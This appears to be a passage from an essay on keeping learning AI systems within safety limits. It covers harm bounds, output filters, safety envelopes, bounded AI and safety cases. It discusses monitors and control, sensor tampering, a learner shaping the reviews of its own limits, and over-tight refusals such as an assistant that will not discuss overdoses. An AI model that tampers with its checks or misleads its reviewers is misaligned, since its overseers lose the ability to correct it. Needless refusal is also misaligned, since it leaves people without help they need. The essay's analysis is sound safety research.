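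The objection seems right for open-ended systems but weaker for narrow ones. In the adaptive shield for trains by Feng and colleagues, the unknowns were a few numbers in an equation of motion, and engineers can test whether that equation describes real trains. It is hard to imagine a comparable test for everything a household robot might encounter. The essay calls the theorem an honest first step and doesn't present its objection as a refutation.

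Proxies are also a problem for Bayesian methods. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the sensors record harm. While the sensors work, both make the same predictions, so no amount of data can favour the first. If the sensors fail, the data will favour the second. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting α low enough to keep both theories under consideration. If the theory about actual harm also counts tampering with the sensors as harmful, the software can try to avoid even the first instance of tampering.

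### Noticing that something is unfamiliar

The standard reply to the problem of unlisted conditions is to use the monitors and fallbacks described earlier, because a monitor can detect unfamiliar conditions even if no designer foresaw them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) includes both in its design for an AI system that makes predictions but has no goals of its own. If answering appears too much more dangerous than withholding the answer, the system withholds it, and a safe fallback policy can take over.

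According to the main theorem of Bengio and colleagues, the probability that training produces a predictor that systematically underestimates harm is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training starts, in any group of predictors with similar training loss. C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The proof does not show that R and C are small, but Bengio and colleagues argue that both plausibly should be, because a predictor would have to make many coordinated errors to be dangerous, and because training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world.

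The theorem also measures danger by what one could reasonably expect from the available data, not by what actually happens. It does not establish whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards. Even an honest predictor could estimate that an icy road is safe if its training data included no icy roads.

Monitors have a similar weakness. They can detect unusual readings, but not a change in what follows from normal ones. If a pharmacy supplies a faster-acting insulin by mistake, the patient's glucose looks normal until the first dose takes effect. A monitor that learns from recent data may adapt to a slow change before raising an alarm. The fallback also has to be safe in conditions nobody planned for. Detection and fallback can greatly reduce the problem of unlisted conditions, especially where consequences appear quickly, but they can't remove it.

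### Too tight or too loose

The insulin controller can show how little room there may be between a limit that is too tight and one that is too loose. In the earlier equation, glucose after the 60-gram meal is 360 − 6 × s × θ, where s is the drop in glucose per unit of insulin. Suppose s is 28 on the patient's most resistant days and 42 on the most sensitive ones. Learning on a run of resistant days pushes θ up to its ceiling, and then a sensitive day follows.

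| Ceiling on θ | Glucose on a resistant day (mg/dl) | Glucose on the sensitive day (mg/dl) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 192 | 108 |
| 1.1 | 175 | 83 |
| 1.3 | 142 | 32 |

The target range for glucose is 70 to 180. The lowest ceiling leaves glucose above that range on days when the patient is resistant to insulin, and the highest could kill the patient. Only the middle ceiling avoids both problems.

The ceiling must be at least 30/s for the lowest s, so that the controller can bring glucose down to 180, and at most 48.3/s for the highest s, so that glucose stays at 70 or above. Both conditions can hold only if the highest s is no more than about 1.6 times the lowest. One person's insulin need can range from a third to three times the planned amount. If changes in sensitivity caused all of that variation, the ratio would be nine, and no fixed ceiling on θ would be both safe and useful. The ceiling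 would have to depend on something the software can measure on the day, and it would be only as reliable as that measurement.

The harm bound involves the same choice. In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues tested it in a simulated game with ten actions and up to 25 turns. Too large a reward caused an explosion that killed the agent. When α was close to 1, the software rarely blocked anything and the agent often died, while an α close to 0 blocked almost every action, so the agent seldom died but earned little. The game had 1,024 equally likely theories, so a 95% guarantee would require α to be below 0.00005, a very cautious setting.

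The risk threshold also matters, since even software given the true theory allowed many deaths when the threshold was a 10% risk of death per action. If every action carried that risk, the chance of dying within 25 turns would be 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%.

For some rules, no filter can avoid the trade-off. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, consider a filter that reads each output of a language model and decides whether to block it. If the model can write any text, a filter that never makes a mistake exists if and only if the rule is decidable, meaning some algorithm can determine for every text whether it breaks the rule.

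The rule "Never write a program that would delete the user's files" is undecidable. For any program P that deletes nothing, a second program can run P and then delete the files. The second program breaks the rule only if P finishes, so a perfect filter would have to determine whether P finishes, which no algorithm can do for all programs. If a rule is undecidable, any filter that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

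The theorem sets no minimum error rate, so a filter could still be right in nearly every case that comes up. Designers can also enforce the rule while the program runs. A monitor that stops the program at the command to delete a file makes no mistakes about that command. Amer and colleagues therefore favour controlling an agent's actions over judging its text in advance. Enforcement is then exact for actions on the list of forbidden ones, but the list may be incomplete. If it covers only deletion, for example, a program could still overwrite the files with zeros.

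They also warn that a tighter limit isn't always safer. For example, an assistant that refuses to discuss overdoses can't warn a parent who has misread a medicine label.

### Who may change the envelope

An envelope that is right today can become wrong later, as a fixed ceiling on insulin would have done for the newly diagnosed patients described earlier. Somebody must therefore be able to widen it, and that power can be misused. An attacker who can raise the maximum dose in a settings menu doesn't need to interfere with the learner. A company may also widen a limit because the limit reduces sales.

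Even honest reviewers will have trouble finding evidence of whether a limit is too tight, because data from inside the envelope are little help in predicting what would happen outside it. Suppose a safety layer has blocked 400 proposed doses in a year and the patient has had no accidents. The limit may be needlessly tight, or it may have prevented 400 overdoses. The log looks the same in both cases, because a blocked dose has no outcome. If the learner also writes the summaries that reviewers read, its mistakes can influence decisions about its own limits.

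Designers can make it easier to tighten an envelope than to widen it. With insulin, for example, any nurse might be able to lower the maximum dose at once, while raising it might require two people, new evidence and an expiry date. This works well when doing less is safer. But too little insulin is also dangerous, so an attacker who could only tighten the limits might still cause serious harm by cutting off the supply.

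Amer and colleagues want anyone who proposes a restriction to identify the people who can challenge it, revise it or suspend the system. Those people need enough information, time and authority to do so, and an approval button alone doesn't count as oversight. Lee and colleagues describe a division of labour in which developers write the safety argument, an independent body checks it, and a registry keeps the approved versions. That way, a company that would profit from a wider envelope isn't the only one judging whether to widen it. Approved change plans settle some of these decisions in advance, but only for changes that somebody foresaw.

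Lee and colleagues also suggest a standard argument for approving an update. It has to show that the new version is no worse than the previous one, and that safety indicators remain within bounds declared beforehand. These bounds provide a fixed reference point, whereas the previous version changes with each update.

### Several learners inside their own limits

Systems that are safe on their own can still cause harm together. Suppose 100 households on a street charge electric cars overnight, and each charger learns when electricity is cheapest. Each car needs 10 kWh, which takes two hours at the charger's limit of 5 kW. If the households charge at different times over eight hours, the average load is 125 kW, well below the 300 kW that the street's transformer can carry. If all the chargers learn to run during the same two cheapest hours, they draw 500 kW and overload the transformer, even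 though each one stays within its limit.

Then all the chargers learn that electricity is cheapest from 2 to 4 a.m., so they all draw 5 kW at once and the load reaches 500 kW. The transformer is badly overloaded, although every charger is within its limit and would pass any test run on it alone.

Reducing each charger's limit to 3 kW would keep the total at 300 kW, but each car would then need three hours and 20 minutes, even on a night when no other car was charging. If another 100 households bought cars, the limit would have to fall to 1.5 kW. A controller at the transformer would be more efficient, because it could share out the 300 kW among the chargers in use. This requires somebody with authority over all the chargers, including those from rival manufacturers. Each charger also needs a rule for when it loses its connection to the controller, such as dropping to 3 kW.

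Limits set relative to another learner's behavior can fail more gradually. Suppose two shops use pricing software, and each program must keep its price within 5% of the other's. If one raises its price from 100 to 105 euros, the other may go to 110.25. If they continue this way, the price reaches about 265 euros after ten moves each, and neither program has broken its rule. A maximum price in euros would have prevented this.

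Some limits combine safely, such as the minimum distance a self-driving car keeps from the car ahead, which Manheim discusses. For newer designs, whether safety limits combine this way is mostly an open question. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues state their guarantee for a single predictor and leave to future work whether safety holds when several predictors interact.

### Bounding effects instead of aligning goals

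Supporters of "bounded AI" argue that limiting an AI system is still more promising than trying to align one with unlimited reach. Aligning such a system would mean ensuring that it pursues good goals in every situation, including those in which nobody can stop it. To bound a system, developers only have to show that it can't do unacceptable damage and that people can interrupt it in time.

One premise of the argument is that a catastrophe would require a combination of abilities, such as long-term planning, persuading people and breaking into computers. Many of the benefits of advanced AI require only some of these. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins and has helped biologists a great deal, but it can't persuade people. Developers should therefore build systems that are strong in one field and too weak elsewhere to be dangerous. They should limit the system's effects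 inside and outside that field, and make sure that people can interrupt them. The less certain developers are about the effects, the more reliable the means of interruption must be.

One objection is that these abilities may not be separable. Supporters writing in early 2025 pointed to models that could answer doctoral-level questions but played noughts and crosses badly. General-purpose models have since become capable in many more fields, so such unevenness is now weak evidence that abilities can be separated. Developers could still leave subjects out of a model's training, but that doesn't help where the useful ability and the dangerous one are the same, as with software that could design either a medicine or a poison.

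Interruption also works only if people notice a problem before the damage is done. This is realistic for an overheating server room but not for a leaked password, which nobody can take back.

A system that starts within its bounds may also leave them by learning, so a bound on its initial abilities is not enough. People can also extend its abilities by connecting it to tools. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* raises this objection to Bengio's wider research programme. Even if a predictor has no goals, no theorem about its training can ensure that nobody will build an agent around it. The 2026 paper accepts that its guarantees don't rule out such use.

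Finally, bounding one company's system does not stop a competitor from building an unbounded one. Supporters hope that useful bounded systems would weaken the case for racing to build more powerful ones. Critics reply that developers would stop at bounded systems only if the world were already more cautious than it is.

Bounding seems easier than alignment for a cooling system or an insulin pump, because the device affects the world in only a few ways, all of which instruments can monitor. A general assistant affects the world mainly through what millions of people do with its answers. To bound those effects, developers would have to predict people's behaviour or severely restrict what the assistant may say. It isn't clear that either is easier than giving the assistant good goals.

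### Safety claims that hold only inside an envelope

Safety cases are an established way for engineers to state a guarantee together with its conditions. A safety case is a structured argument, made up of claims, evidence, and the reasoning that connects them, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Lee and colleagues describe one type called the "envelope-constrained claim", which is a claim that a system is safe while it stays within a validated envelope and that it moves to a safe state if it leaves.

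For the insulin controller, such a claim might be that it is acceptably safe with θ at most 1.1 for adults whose glucose falls by 28 to 42 mg/dl per unit of insulin, and that it returns to the doctor's fixed settings if a patient's sensitivity leaves that range. The manufacturer then has to support four separate claims: that the controller is safe inside the envelope, that the monitor detects when the patient leaves it, that the switch happens in time, and that the fixed settings are safe after the switch.

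Strong evidence for one of these claims can't make up for weak evidence for another. Suppose the probability of serious harm inside the envelope is 1 in 100,000 per day. The patient leaves the envelope on one day in 100, and the monitor misses 2% of these exits, so an undetected exit happens about once in 5,000 days. If a tenth of undetected exits lead to serious harm, they add a risk of about 1 in 50,000 per day, twice the risk inside the envelope. More testing inside the envelope would not reduce this larger risk.

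Other safety claims concern what a system is able to do. Lee and colleagues distinguish claims that depend on outside controls, such as "this system can run only approved tools", from claims that depend on the model itself, such as "this system refuses dangerous requests". For a system that keeps learning, the first kind is more durable because it remains valid after any update that leaves the controls intact. The second kind needs new evidence after each update, because further training can weaken refusals and even cause emergent misalignment.

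Lee and colleagues want safety cases to list the changes that require a new check. They reviewed 112 studies and found that at most about 10% connected safety claims to monitoring during use and to the decisions that should follow from it.
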